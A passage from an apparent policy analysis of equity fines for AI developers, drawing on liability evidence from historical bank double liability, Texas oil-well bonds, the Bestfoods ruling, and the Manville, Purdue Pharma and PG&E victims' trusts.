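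The commission also thought it inappropriate to force outside shareholders on small family companies. Supporters of equity fines agree, and would use them only against large companies. This leaves unresolved how to treat large companies without a public share price, such as OpenAI.

In 1981, Coffee anticipated the objection that equity fines would deprive risky industries of capital. He replied that companies seldom raised money by issuing stock at the time, but Anthropic raised $117.6 billion that way in November 2026. If investors had expected a 1% chance of a fine that took half the company, they would have paid roughly $590 million less for those shares. Such a discount would encourage care only if investors could tell careful developers from careless ones. Coffee trusted professional analysts to do this, partly by looking at past convictions. But no frontier developer has yet caused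 a catastrophe, and outsiders see only part of developers' safety testing.

### Does the company take fewer risks afterwards?

A fine also affects how a company behaves after paying it. Suppose a founder owns all of a debt-free company worth $10 billion, and a court fines it $8 billion. The company can borrow $8 billion to pay in cash, or give a victims' fund 80% of its shares. Either way, the founder is left with a stake worth $2 billion.

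The founder then faces three choices. A rushed product release has an even chance of making the business worth $14 billion or $4 billion, which lowers its expected value by $1 billion. A precaution costs the company $50 million and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company. Extra work by the founder would add $30 million to the company's value, but the founder would pay $10 million to avoid doing it.

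| Choice | Net effect on everyone with a stake | Founder's gain after borrowing | Founder's gain after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed release | −$1 billion | +$1 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Precaution | +$50 million | −$30 million | +$10 million |
| Extra work | +$20 million | +$20 million | −$4 million |

After borrowing, the founder gambles on the release. If it succeeds, the founder keeps $6 billion after repaying the loan. If it fails, the founder gets nothing and the lenders lose half their money. The founder's average payoff is $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for doing nothing. The founder also skips the precaution, because 1% of a $2 billion stake is only $20 million. After dilution, the founder bears a fifth of every gain and loss, and so makes the right decision about both the release and the precaution.

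Dilution is worse for effort because the founder does all the extra work but receives only a fifth of the value it creates. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed both problems in their 1976 article *Theory of the Firm*. Managers who share ownership with outsiders have less reason to work hard, and heavy debts encourage owners to gamble.

The example exaggerates both effects. Lenders can write limits on risk into a loan or refuse to lend, and a company that pays from spare cash takes on no new debt. Anthropic could pay a $20 billion fine that way. Dilution would also reduce effort less at a company where nobody owns a large stake. A founder with 2% of the shares would have 1.8% after a fine of a tenth of the company. And many of the precautions a frontier developer needs, such as better security and more testing, are company expenses. Dilution doesn't change the decision to pay for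 them, because it reduces each owner's share of the cost and the benefit by the same proportion.

A developer could also undo some of the effect on its staff by granting them new shares to keep them from leaving. This would dilute the other owners' stakes, including the victims' fund's if it had not yet sold its shares. Coffee's separate proposal to restrict executives' incentive pay while a convicted company is on probation could prevent such grants to senior managers, but the company might then lose some of them to a rival.

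## Bank owners, oil drillers and chemical plants: what changed when owners had more to lose

No country has used equity fines on a large scale, so nobody can directly measure whether the threat of one makes companies more careful. But lawmakers and judges have sometimes changed the most that a company's owners could lose (A in the judgment-proof model), and economists have studied the effects. The best evidence comes from American banks before 1933, Texas oil drillers after 2001, and chemical plants after a 1998 Supreme Court ruling.

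### Bank shareholders who could owe money

For more than a century, shareholders in most American banks had "double liability". If a bank failed, someone holding shares with a par value of $100 (the amount originally paid in for them) lost the shares and could also owe up to $100 more to the bank's depositors and other creditors. Senator Sherman, who helped design the national banking system in 1864, said the rule was meant to keep owners and directors "from engaging in hazardous operations".

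All nationally chartered banks had double liability, but a few states did not impose it on the banks they chartered. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, used this difference to compare about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. They matched six states with ordinary limited liability, such as New Jersey and Missouri, to six neighbors with double liability, such as New York and Kentucky. They chose each pair from the same Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently. They also compared banks only with others of similar size, since small banks failed much more often.

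| What happened to the bank, 1929 to February 1933 | Double liability | Limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | 15% | 19% |
| Taken over by another bank | 9% | 14% |
| Closed temporarily | 3% | 2% |
| Raised new capital because of losses | 2% | 3% |
| Any of these | 29% | 37% |

In the last row, banks with limited liability got into trouble 29% more often, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. If liability made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

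The limited-liability banks did not look riskier on their 1928 balance sheets, which showed levels of debt and cash similar to the other group's. The authors infer that limited-liability banks either made riskier loans before the crash or gambled after their first losses. Unpaid loans explain more of the extra closures than bank runs do.

Double liability is a good test of incentives because shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed. Unlike a larger reserve of capital, that money could not keep a bank afloat, so it could make banks safer only by changing how people behaved beforehand. Double liability also raised the most that shareholders could lose by only about 50%, measured by the bank's own accounts, because paid-in capital made up about half of a typical bank's equity.

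One weakness is that the biggest difference is in takeovers, which are not always a sign of failure. The authors reply that the merged bank wrote down its capital in 84% of the takeovers with usable records. A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only 12 states, which may have differed in other ways. The authors found no consistent differences in capital rules, lending restrictions or the quality of supervision, but controlling for all of these together shrinks the gap from 8.4 points to 6.3. They also used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to allow for local conditions. This raised the gap to 10 points but made it less certain, as a gap that size would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

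Earlier studies disagree with one another. Richard Grossman, who used state totals for 1892 to 1930, found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises, including 1930. Kris Mitchener found no significant relationship in county data for 1929 to 1933. Another study, of about 40 New York City banks, found that those with limited liability held less volatile assets. This may be because depositors have more reason to watch a bank closely when its shareholders owe them nothing extra. Aldunate and colleagues tracked individual banks and matched them by size and place, which state and county totals do not allow. Their result deserves more weight, but it doesn't settle the question.

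### Bankers who married at the right time

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bank managers rather than shareholders. In the mid-19th century, a woman's property generally went to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. New England states then passed laws that let wives keep their property separate. A banker who married after such a law had less to lose than a colleague who had married before it.

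Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after the laws borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen most.

More cautious bankers might have refused to finance worthwhile but risky projects. *For Richer, for Poorer*, a Cato Institute brief on the same research, checked for this in about 1,000 firms from the 1870 census. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have bought steam engines, then an expensive new technology. It made no difference whether the local bank presidents had married before or after the laws. Steam power is only one kind of investment, so the test cannot rule out that bankers lent less for other projects.

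Double liability disappeared soon after 1933, partly because the federal government created deposit insurance and partly because shareholders resented the rule. Many had received bills when they were already in financial trouble, and many had played no part in running the banks. The objection that penalties hurt innocent shareholders therefore helped end a policy that probably worked. An equity fine should cause less anger, because it reduces what shareholders own without sending them a bill.

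### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, somebody has to plug it. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025) describes unused wells that leak brine and methane. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to pay. A small driller could therefore pump a well for years and leave taxpayers with the cost of plugging it.

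In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the driller doesn't clean up. Drillers could buy the bond from an insurer. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a driller's finances and safety record, so careless drillers paid more from the start.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start. The state regulator assigns each company a month to renew its annual license, and each needed a bond at its first renewal after February 2002. Similar companies therefore came under the rule at different times over a year, and none could choose when.

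Many small companies left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the percentage that left each year, counting each year from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
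| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest of these businesses sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year. Exits fell below their earlier level in 2003, so the bonds may have hastened some exits that would have happened anyway.

Most of the wells kept producing. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of companies changed hands, compared with 9.0% in neighboring years. Much of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Among the smallest four-fifths of companies, output fell by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them, and some of the production that ended may have cost society more than it was worth.

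Pollution fell as well. Companies that left the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69%.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The blowout estimate compares statewide totals before and after the law, so something else could have contributed to the fall. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%. The estimated change in abandoned wells is much more reliable, because it was almost the same with or without Louisiana. Some of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving rather than from companies taking more care. Violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones.

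Large drillers had less reason to respond, because their bonds were small compared with their clean-up costs. A company with 100 wells or more had to post $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging a well cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The Pulitzer Center (2021) found that bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. The number of orphan wells fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, the law firm GDHM reports, but had risen to 9,715 by August 2015.

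Raising the bonds would have been politically difficult. As early as 2003, legislators considered letting drillers with good pollution records pay a fee instead of posting a bond. The bill's supporters argued that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

Companies can also escape clean-up costs by selling old wells to someone who cannot pay. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue. The wells then produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but the new owners were less likely to plug them. Transfers are common, with 8% of wells in the four states they studied changing operator in a typical year, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil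 and Gas Wells*.

### Parent companies with less to lose

The 1980 Superfund law lets the US Environmental Protection Agency charge the "owners or operators" of a toxic site for cleaning it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up of a priority site costs $43 million, and a few cost billions. Limited liability did not always protect parent companies from these bills. Before 1998, seven of the eleven numbered federal appeals courts treated a parent as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if it could have.

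The Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). After the ruling, a parent company was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself, though a court could still hold it liable as an owner in cases such as fraud. Parents of plants in the seven regions now had less to lose, while little changed for plants elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, followed plants in both groups from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The study compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, so a change across a whole company or in the use of one chemical could not explain the increase.

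Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. However, improvements to production processes that would have cut pollution became 15% to 17% less common. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not have affected. The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries with poor payment records, which were most likely to leave a clean-up bill unpaid.

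Executive pay also mattered. Akey and Appel divided listed companies by how much their executives gained when the share price became more volatile. Executives with stock options often gain from volatility, because they profit from a big rise but can lose no more than the options' value in a crash. Pollution rose at companies where executives gained a lot from volatility and did not clearly change at the others. Akey and Appel warn that the groups differed in other ways, so pay may not be the whole explanation.

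The 5% to 9% figure is only a rough estimate. About 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. The result can then depend on the unit. A rise from zero to 100 pounds increases the logarithm by 4.6, but the same rise measured in tons increases it by only 0.05. The percentages also describe the change in the average logarithm, not in the number of pounds. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Akey and Appel got similar results after adding 1,000 pounds instead of one, and they also found an increase among plants that had already been polluting the ground.

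### What carries over to AI developers

In the bank and chemical studies, people changed precautions that outsiders could not easily see when the amount they could lose changed. An AI developer makes many choices about such precautions, including how long to test a model and how much to spend on security. This evidence makes it harder to argue that owners ignore their maximum loss.

These cases are weaker evidence for equity fines in particular, because none of the rules diluted owners. The Texas law required a guarantee before any harm occurred. Double liability could cost bank shareholders more than their shares were worth, and before *Bestfoods* a parent company could lose more than its stake in a subsidiary, whereas an equity fine can take no more than the whole company. Still, if the imaginary developer expects fines to be limited to its cash, equity fines could raise its maximum loss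 as much as twentyfold, far more than the 50% increase for bank shareholders.

But about 15% of the banks with double liability closed for good in roughly four years, while the imaginary developer faces only a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe. Owners may give less thought to a remote danger than the simple model assumes. The Texas bond requirement avoided this problem because drillers had to pay for a bond even if they thought an accident would never happen. A bond would therefore address Trout's worry about overconfident founders better than an equity fine would. However, insurers could judge a driller by its past violations, and no frontier developer has a record of catastrophes to judge.

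The harms were also easy to count and trace. Texas knew which company had abandoned a well, and plants reported their emissions of each chemical. Creditors did not have to prove why a bank had failed before its shareholders owed them money. If a terrorist used several AI models to plan an attack, a court would have to decide how much each developer had contributed.

AI developers could use subsidiaries to limit their losses in much the same way. Suppose a developer worth $1,000 billion moves its most dangerous research into a subsidiary worth $20 billion. If a court orders the subsidiary to issue new shares, the parent can lose at most $20 billion. The fine would have to be in the parent's shares to put the other $980 billion at risk. An equity fine law would also need to cover sales of dangerous projects to smaller companies, or developers could shed liability that way, as oil companies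 do with old wells.

It also matters whether the people who stand to lose money are the ones making decisions. Bank managers and directors typically owned substantial stakes, and state laws required each director to hold a minimum number of shares. The New England study also supports this, although personal liability for managers is closer to a clawback than to dilution. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are meant to have no stake in the company.

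Anthropic's staff are more exposed, and their existing options should not encourage gambling the way options did at the chemical companies. Because the purchase price is so low, halving the $83 share price would cut the value of an average option by about 52%, almost the same proportion as a share. New options with a purchase price near the current share price could encourage gambling, because their holders would have much less to lose and could still gain a lot if a risk paid off.

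Double liability also partly dealt with owners who sold before a penalty arrived. Anyone who sold bank shares after the bank got into trouble remained liable. Some states also kept sellers liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank was still open when they sold. A year would probably be too short for an AI developer, and tracing sellers would be harder if its shares traded daily on a stock exchange.

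## Johns Manville and Purdue Pharma: companies handed over for their victims

Johns Manville, which made asbestos products, and Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, could not pay the people they had harmed, so their owners lost most or all of the companies. These are the closest large examples of owners losing a company to its victims, although both losses were negotiated in bankruptcy rather than imposed as equity fines.

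### How a trust came to own Manville

Manville sold more than 600 asbestos products, from pipe insulation to cement, between 1858 and the 1970s. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 45 years to appear. Workers began suing in the 1960s, and by 1982 Manville faced more than 16,500 lawsuits, with over 400 new ones each month, according to *Resolving Asbestos Claims* (Smith, 1990). Smith ran the trust that later took over these claims.

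Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, while still "financially healthy" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). According to Smith, the company had commissioned a survey that predicted billions of dollars in future claims. Its auditors wanted that liability on the balance sheet, which would have let its lenders demand early repayment. Manville therefore entered bankruptcy with a working business worth handing over.

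The reorganization took six years. In November 1988, the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust took over all the asbestos injury claims, and the company went on trading without them. U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D. New York's *Findley v. Blinken* (1990) lists what the trust received:

- about $1.06 billion in cash and insurance money
- two Manville bonds that would pay $1.8 billion in installments between 1991 and 2014
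- up to 20% of Manville's profits from 1992, for as long as victims had unpaid claims
- 24 million common shares, half of the total, and preferred shares that it could convert into 72 million more

After conversion, the trust would hold 96 million of 120 million shares, or 80%. The dilution formula gives the same number. If others hold 24 million shares, a fund needs 24 million × 0.8 / 0.2 = 96 million shares to own 80% of the company.

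### Out of cash in eighteen months

Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims by 2049. The trust received more than 100,000 in its first year, according to its chief financial officer (Lederer, 2005, *Testimony of Mark Lederer*). It also paid about $42,000 per claim on average, more than planners had expected, and paid the oldest claims in full. By the spring of 1990, it had almost no money left to spend.

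The trust still had plenty of assets on paper, but it could not easily turn them into cash. The first bond payment was not due until August 1991, and the plan restricted sales of the trust's assets. The trust valued what it owned in June 1990 as follows.

| Asset | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $126 million |
| Manville bonds | $449 million to $512 million |
| Claim on Manville's future profits | $137 million to $273 million |
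| 96 million Manville shares at $5.75 | $552 million |
| Total | $1,264 million to $1,463 million |

About nine-tenths of the total depended on Manville staying in business. The value of the shares was the most uncertain part. A buyer seeking control might have paid more than the market price, and the trust's adviser suggested $15.09 a share, which would have valued the stake at about $1.4 billion, but few bidders were likely at that price.

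The court asked Marvin Frankel, a former judge, to work out whether the trust could meet its obligations. He put its assets at $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion and its debts to victims at about $6.9 billion, and concluded that "however insolvency is defined, the Trust is deeply insolvent". Even with 80% of the company, the bonds and the insurance money, the trust could cover only 30% to 39% of what it owed.

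Courts froze nearly all payments from 1990 to 1995, except to people in extreme hardship. When payments resumed, the trust paid 10% of each claim's value, and in June 2001 it cut this to 5%. Under rules adopted in 2002, a typical claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, was worth $350,000. At 5%, the victim or the victim's family would get $17,500.

Early claimants received much more. The trust settled more than 15,500 claims from before the bankruptcy for about $640 million, or roughly $41,000 each. By September 2005, it had resolved over 650,000 claims and paid out $3.4 billion, an average of about $5,000. Smith advised designers of such funds to pay every claimant the same portion from the start if they don't know how many claims will come. This would be even more important after an AI catastrophe, because forecasters would have no record of similar disasters.

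Coffee expected a fund paid in shares to compensate victims more cheaply than a class action. The trust's own costs through 1990 were only about 10% of settlements, or about half that excluding the cost of defending lawsuits. However, its general counsel had heard that victims' lawyers were taking between a third and a half of what it paid out. Claimants could sue the trust if it had not settled within 120 days, and it often missed that deadline because so many claims were arriving.

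### Waiting for the company to recover

In September 1990, Manville agreed to provide the trust with about $520 million more over seven years. According to the Bangor Daily News, it would do this by paying special dividends to all its shareholders. The trust owned 80% of the shares, so Manville would have to pay out about $650 million, of which about $130 million would go to the other shareholders.

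Manville paid one such dividend in December 1992, at $1.04 a share, which gave the trust about $100 million. JM Retirees (1993), a newsletter for former employees, quotes a prediction that the trust was "always going to be short of money" and a remark that many claimants had since died.

The trust wanted to sell the company so that the money for victims would not all depend on one roofing and insulation business. In June 2000, it agreed to sell to a group of private investors, but the deal collapsed that December. Roofing Contractor's *Buffett Company to Buy Johns Manville* attributes the collapse to disappointing earnings at Manville and a weak industry, while Warren Buffett writes that the investors could not raise the money.

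Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company, offered $13 a share in cash the following Monday, and the trustees tentatively accepted the next day. Floor Trends' *Buffet to buy building product maker Johns Manville* reports nearly 148 million shares, for a total of about $1.92 billion. The trust owned 76% of them, worth roughly $1.46 billion. *Warren Buffett’s 2000 Shareholder Letter* gives the price as about $1.8 billion, probably because Manville was buying $135 million of the trust's shares. The sale closed in 2001.

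The trust did well by holding its shares, which rose from $5.75 to $13 in ten years, a gain of about 8.5% a year before dividends. If it had sold them at the market price in 1990, it would have received only $552 million. But sick claimants could not wait ten years as easily as the trust could, and a weaker company might have gone bankrupt again while the trust held its shares. Wildfire victims of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric faced a similar risk, because their trust had to sell its shares on the stock market.

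The trust's assets were worth about $2.05 billion when it opened, according to *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (Austern, 2002). Their face value was over $3 billion, but much of that would arrive only over decades. By September 2005, the trust had paid out $3.4 billion and still had $1.7 billion, mostly because of investment gains and income. As of 2026, the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million people, according to Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims. The trust had about $600 million left at the end of 2023, according to *Quick Facts About Johns Manville*.

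### Victims as controlling owners

An ordinary equity fine would give a victims' fund a minority stake, which its trustee would soon sell. By contrast, the Manville trust, which Smith wrote "in effect, owns Manville", was the company's controlling shareholder for more than a decade and also its largest creditor.

The trustees' legal duty was to preserve and increase the money available for people with asbestos claims. They were personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and the trust spent over $2 million a year insuring them and its directors. Although they acted for people harmed by the company's carelessness, they had no duty to make it more careful to protect others, except where a new disaster would reduce the value of the shares.

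Suppose a victims' trust owned 80% of an AI developer after a catastrophe. If releasing a risky new model would add $10 billion to the developer's value, the trust's stake would gain $8 billion, so the trustees would have much the same reason to approve the release as the old owners would have had. This incentive was less of a problem at Manville, which had stopped making nearly all of its asbestos products before it went bankrupt. An AI developer would probably keep selling the same kind of product that had caused the harm. Some victims might also object to owning any part of the company, as happened when Clearview AI offered a stake instead of cash.

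A trust that owned most of Anthropic's ordinary shares would depend on the company as heavily as the Manville trust did, but the founders would still outvote it, so it could not offer a buyer control in return for a higher price. Berkshire paid about a fifth more than the market price for Manville. A similar premium on an 80% stake in Anthropic, at its listing price, would be nearly $180 billion.

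### Purdue's owners give up the company

Purdue belonged to one family, the Sacklers. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing many claims over its part in the opioid crisis. The claimants included state and local governments, tribes, hospitals and individual victims.

Purdue Pharma (2021) announced the first plan that a court approved. It would have turned the company into a new business called Knoa Pharma, owned by the National Opioid Abatement Trust, a fund to address the opioid crisis. The Sacklers would also have contributed money, and by 2022 their offer was $5.5 billion, according to ABF Journal. In return, the plan would have protected them from opioid lawsuits, even those brought by people who had not agreed to it.

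The Supreme Court rejected this in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Bankruptcy can release a company from its debts, but the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy. The Court held that bankruptcy law does not let a judge cancel claims against people who have not filed, unless the claimants consent. Purdue and its creditors had to negotiate again.

In the new deal, the Sacklers agreed to pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over 15 years and give up the company, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*. That is $1 billion to $1.5 billion more than in 2022, though the ruling may not be the only reason for the increase. Anyone who does not join the settlement can still sue them. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that over 99% of voting creditors supported the plan. The few objectors at trial represented themselves, and most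 thought the plan let the Sacklers off too lightly.

The court approved the plan on November 18, 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026). Purdue then ceased to exist, and Knoa Pharma took over its business. Knoa Pharma (2026) named Michael Goettler as chief executive from July 6. The company still makes limited quantities of opioid painkillers, along with medicines that reverse overdoses and treat addiction.

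The final plan separates compensation from ownership more than Manville's did. An independent nonprofit, the Knoa Foundation, owns Knoa, and claimants are paid mostly in cash through nine trusts. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* reports that individual victims will get up to $865 million, less than 12% of the roughly $7.4 billion total. They do not have to wait for Knoa to do well, because a trust for them received about $815 million on the first day. Some of the conflict of interest remains, because Knoa's excess revenue goes to state and local governments and the foundation for work on the opioid crisis, so those governments will have a little more to spend if Knoa, which sells opioids, does well.

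### When the money has already left the company

Purdue itself was due to pay roughly $900 million of the $7.4 billion settlement, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Nearly nine-tenths of the total is to come from the family's fortune. An equity fine on Purdue could not have reached that fortune, because new shares give a fund part of what a company owns now, not what it has already paid to its owners.

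Suppose a family owns a developer worth $100 billion and expects that a disaster would lead to a heavy penalty. It takes out $75 billion in dividends over ten years, leaving a company worth $25 billion. A court then gives a victims' fund 80% of the shares. The fund gets shares worth $20 billion, and the family keeps $5 billion in shares and $75 billion in cash. A penalty meant to take 80% of the family's wealth has taken 20%, so it is also a weaker deterrent.

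Courts can reverse some payments to owners, mainly those that a company made while insolvent or to keep money from its creditors. But the time limit for reversing them is usually only a few years, and it is hard to show that a company was insolvent before anyone knew how much harm it had done. A bond like the one Texas required of its oil drillers avoids this problem.

The Sacklers were also easier to pursue than most shareholders because family members had sat on Purdue's board, so claimants could accuse them of personal wrongdoing. Limited liability would not protect an AI developer's founder who personally hid a dangerous test result, though it would protect a pension fund that had collected dividends without knowing about the result.

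Dividends are not yet a large concern at Anthropic, whose ordinary business roughly breaks even. Buying back shares from founders or staff would have much the same effect as paying dividends, since cash would leave the company, and the sellers would no longer have those shares to lose. An equity fine law could limit dividends and buybacks after a serious incident until the developer had settled any claims.

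### Did anyone take more care?

Any effect of these cases on other companies is hard to measure, because neither allows the kind of comparison that economists used for banks and oil drillers. Asbestos use in the United States began its steep decline after 1973, nine years before Manville filed for bankruptcy and 15 years before the trust received its shares, so lawsuits and growing knowledge of the dangers are more likely causes than the loss of the company. By 2002, asbestos claims had bankrupted more than 50 companies, but much of the exposure behind those claims came before 1982, so the bankruptcies do not show that Manville's example failed to deter those companies.

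The delay alone would have made the penalty weak. In the industries Austern sampled, people who filed claims in 2000 had typically first been exposed between 1958 and 1961. If a Manville shareholder in 1960 had known that carelessness would cost $100 in 1988, and could earn 8% a year elsewhere, preventing that loss would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than $12.

Manville had been a public company since 1927, so most of its 1960 shareholders also had 28 years to sell. Purdue had the same owners throughout, which should have made the threat of losing the company more effective. But OxyContin went on sale in 1996, and the family gave up Purdue 30 years later, after making its fortune.

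The Sacklers' payments are also spread over many years, which lowers their present value. If the family paid $6.5 billion in total, with $1.5 billion at the start and the rest in 15 equal yearly installments, the payments would be worth about $5 billion today at 5% interest. The actual schedule is worth somewhat more because it puts more of the money in the early years. Someone tempted to copy Purdue would compare the present value with decades of profits.

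A sudden AI catastrophe would shorten the delay, because people would know about a pandemic or a collapsed power grid within weeks. The legal process would still take time. Manville spent six years in bankruptcy and Purdue nearly seven. Discounted at 8% a year, a loss seven years away counts for about 58% of its full value, compared with 12% in the asbestos example. A slower harm, such as a hidden flaw that an AI model had written into widely used software, could go unnoticed for much longer.

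## Pacific Gas and Electric: wildfire victims paid in shares

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to much of northern and central California, caused the Camp Fire of November 2018. The fire killed 85 people and burned down almost 14,000 homes in the Paradise area, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*. In July 2020, the company gave almost a quarter of its shares to a trust for fire victims. Unlike Manville's trust, which took control of Manville, this trust held a minority stake and sold it on the stock market, much as Coffee had imagined for an equity fine. But PG&E negotiated this payment in bankruptcy, and no court imposed it as a punishment.

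### A company nobody could close

PG&E also faced claims over the Butte Fire of 2015 and the North Bay fires of 2017. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting wildfire liabilities of more than $30 billion. It could not simply close, because millions of people needed its electricity. The state or another company could have taken over, but would still have had to run the same power lines and pay to repair them. A cash penalty large enough to hurt PG&E would have competed for money with the maintenance that prevents fires.

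In May 2020, California's utility regulator set a $200 million fine for the 2017 and 2018 fires but permanently suspended it. The regulator still made shareholders absorb about $1.9 billion in costs, much of it for wildfire safety work, that customers might otherwise have paid.

PG&E's criminal penalty was small. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, for which California law caps a company's fine at $10,000 each, as Fortune (2020) explains. With other charges and fees, the fine came to $3.48 million, and PG&E paid another $500,000 toward the cost of the investigation. The judge said a person would have faced 90 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E ordered to pay $4 million for Camp fire that killed 84* (2020). The fine cost shareholders less than a cent a share. Two weeks later, PG&E gave the victims' trust shares worth over 1,200 times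 the fine.

### Half the settlement in shares

By October 2019, PG&E had agreed to pay insurers and public bodies $12 billion. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that lawyers for the remaining victims wanted $13.5 billion and that PG&E had offered at most $8.4 billion. The two sides settled on a nominal $13.5 billion, made up of $5.4 billion in cash in July 2020, $1.35 billion in cash by January 2022, and $6.75 billion in shares. PG&E was to fund the later cash payments from tax savings.

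The insurers and governments got only cash, according to ABI, so the people who had lost homes and relatives took a risk that large institutions could have borne more easily.

The settlement converted dollars into shares by valuing PG&E at 14.9 times its forecast earnings for 2021, according to *Declaration of Eric Lowrey* (Lowrey, 2020), a statement for victims who opposed PG&E's plans. PG&E forecast $2.04 billion, which valued the company at $30.4 billion and gave victims 22.2% of it. A higher forecast meant fewer shares for victims. If PG&E had forecast $1.8 billion, they would have received 25.2%.

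The final plan set the trust's stake at 22.19% of PG&E's stock. Fire Victim Trust's *Schedule 13D* (2020) gives 24.6%, based on the shares that existed on July 1, 2020. The lower figure implies a total about 208 million shares larger, probably because it includes shares PG&E had agreed to issue later. PG&E also promised the trust extra shares if a stock offering grew, and delivered 748,415 that August. The extra shares protected the trust's percentage of the company, but not the dollar value of its stake.

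The victims' official committee had argued that the trust must receive stock worth $6.75 billion. PG&E cautioned voters that the stock's market value could be higher or lower. More than 85% of the victims who voted accepted the plan. Rejecting it would have been risky, because PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, to qualify for a new state wildfire fund.

### From $6.75 billion to $4.3 billion and back

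The table shows what happened to the trust's 477.7 million shares, based on its audited accounts in Fire Victim Trust (2023) and its later announcements. The July 2023 figures are estimates that assume a share price between those of the April and December sales.

| Date | Shares held or sold | Value | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the formula | 477.7 million | $6.75 billion | $14.13 |
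| Delivery, mid-2020 | 477.7 million | $4.31 billion | $9.03 |
| Held at end of 2020 | 477.7 million | $5.95 billion | $12.46 |
| Held at end of 2021 | 477.7 million | $5.80 billion | $12.14 |
| Sold during 2022 | 230 million | $3.11 billion | $13.52 |
| Sold in January 2023 | 60 million | $0.92 billion | $15.26 |
| Sold in April 2023 | 60 million | $0.97 billion | $16.11 |
| Sold in July 2023 | 60 million | about $1.0 billion | about $17 |
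| Sold in December 2023 | 67.7 million | about $1.2 billion | about $18 |

The shares were worth 36% less than promised when the trust received them, but the trust eventually sold them for about $7.2 billion. Discounted at 5% a year, those sales were worth about $6.4 billion in July 2020. The victims came close to getting the amount the formula had promised, but only because the share price recovered while they waited.

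Compensation for victims of PG&E's earlier fires depended partly on how much damage its later fires did. In July 2021, when the trust still held all its shares, a PG&E power line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The shares were trading around $10 at about that time and needed to reach about $14 for the settlement to be worth $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*.

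Tax was one reason for the trust to delay selling its shares. If it had sold shares for $11 each that were worth $9 when it received them, it would normally have owed federal tax of 37% and California tax of 8.84% on the gain. Fire Victim Trust (2021) calculates that the tax on the whole holding would have exceeded $400 million.

PG&E could avoid the tax by choosing to have the trust's assets treated as its own for tax purposes. For each sale, the trust would swap a block of its shares for the same number of new PG&E shares and sell those immediately. Neither PG&E nor the trust would then owe tax on the gain. The IRS approved these steps in a private ruling, and PG&E and the trust signed the agreement in July 2021 (PG&E, 2021). The trust began selling in 2022.

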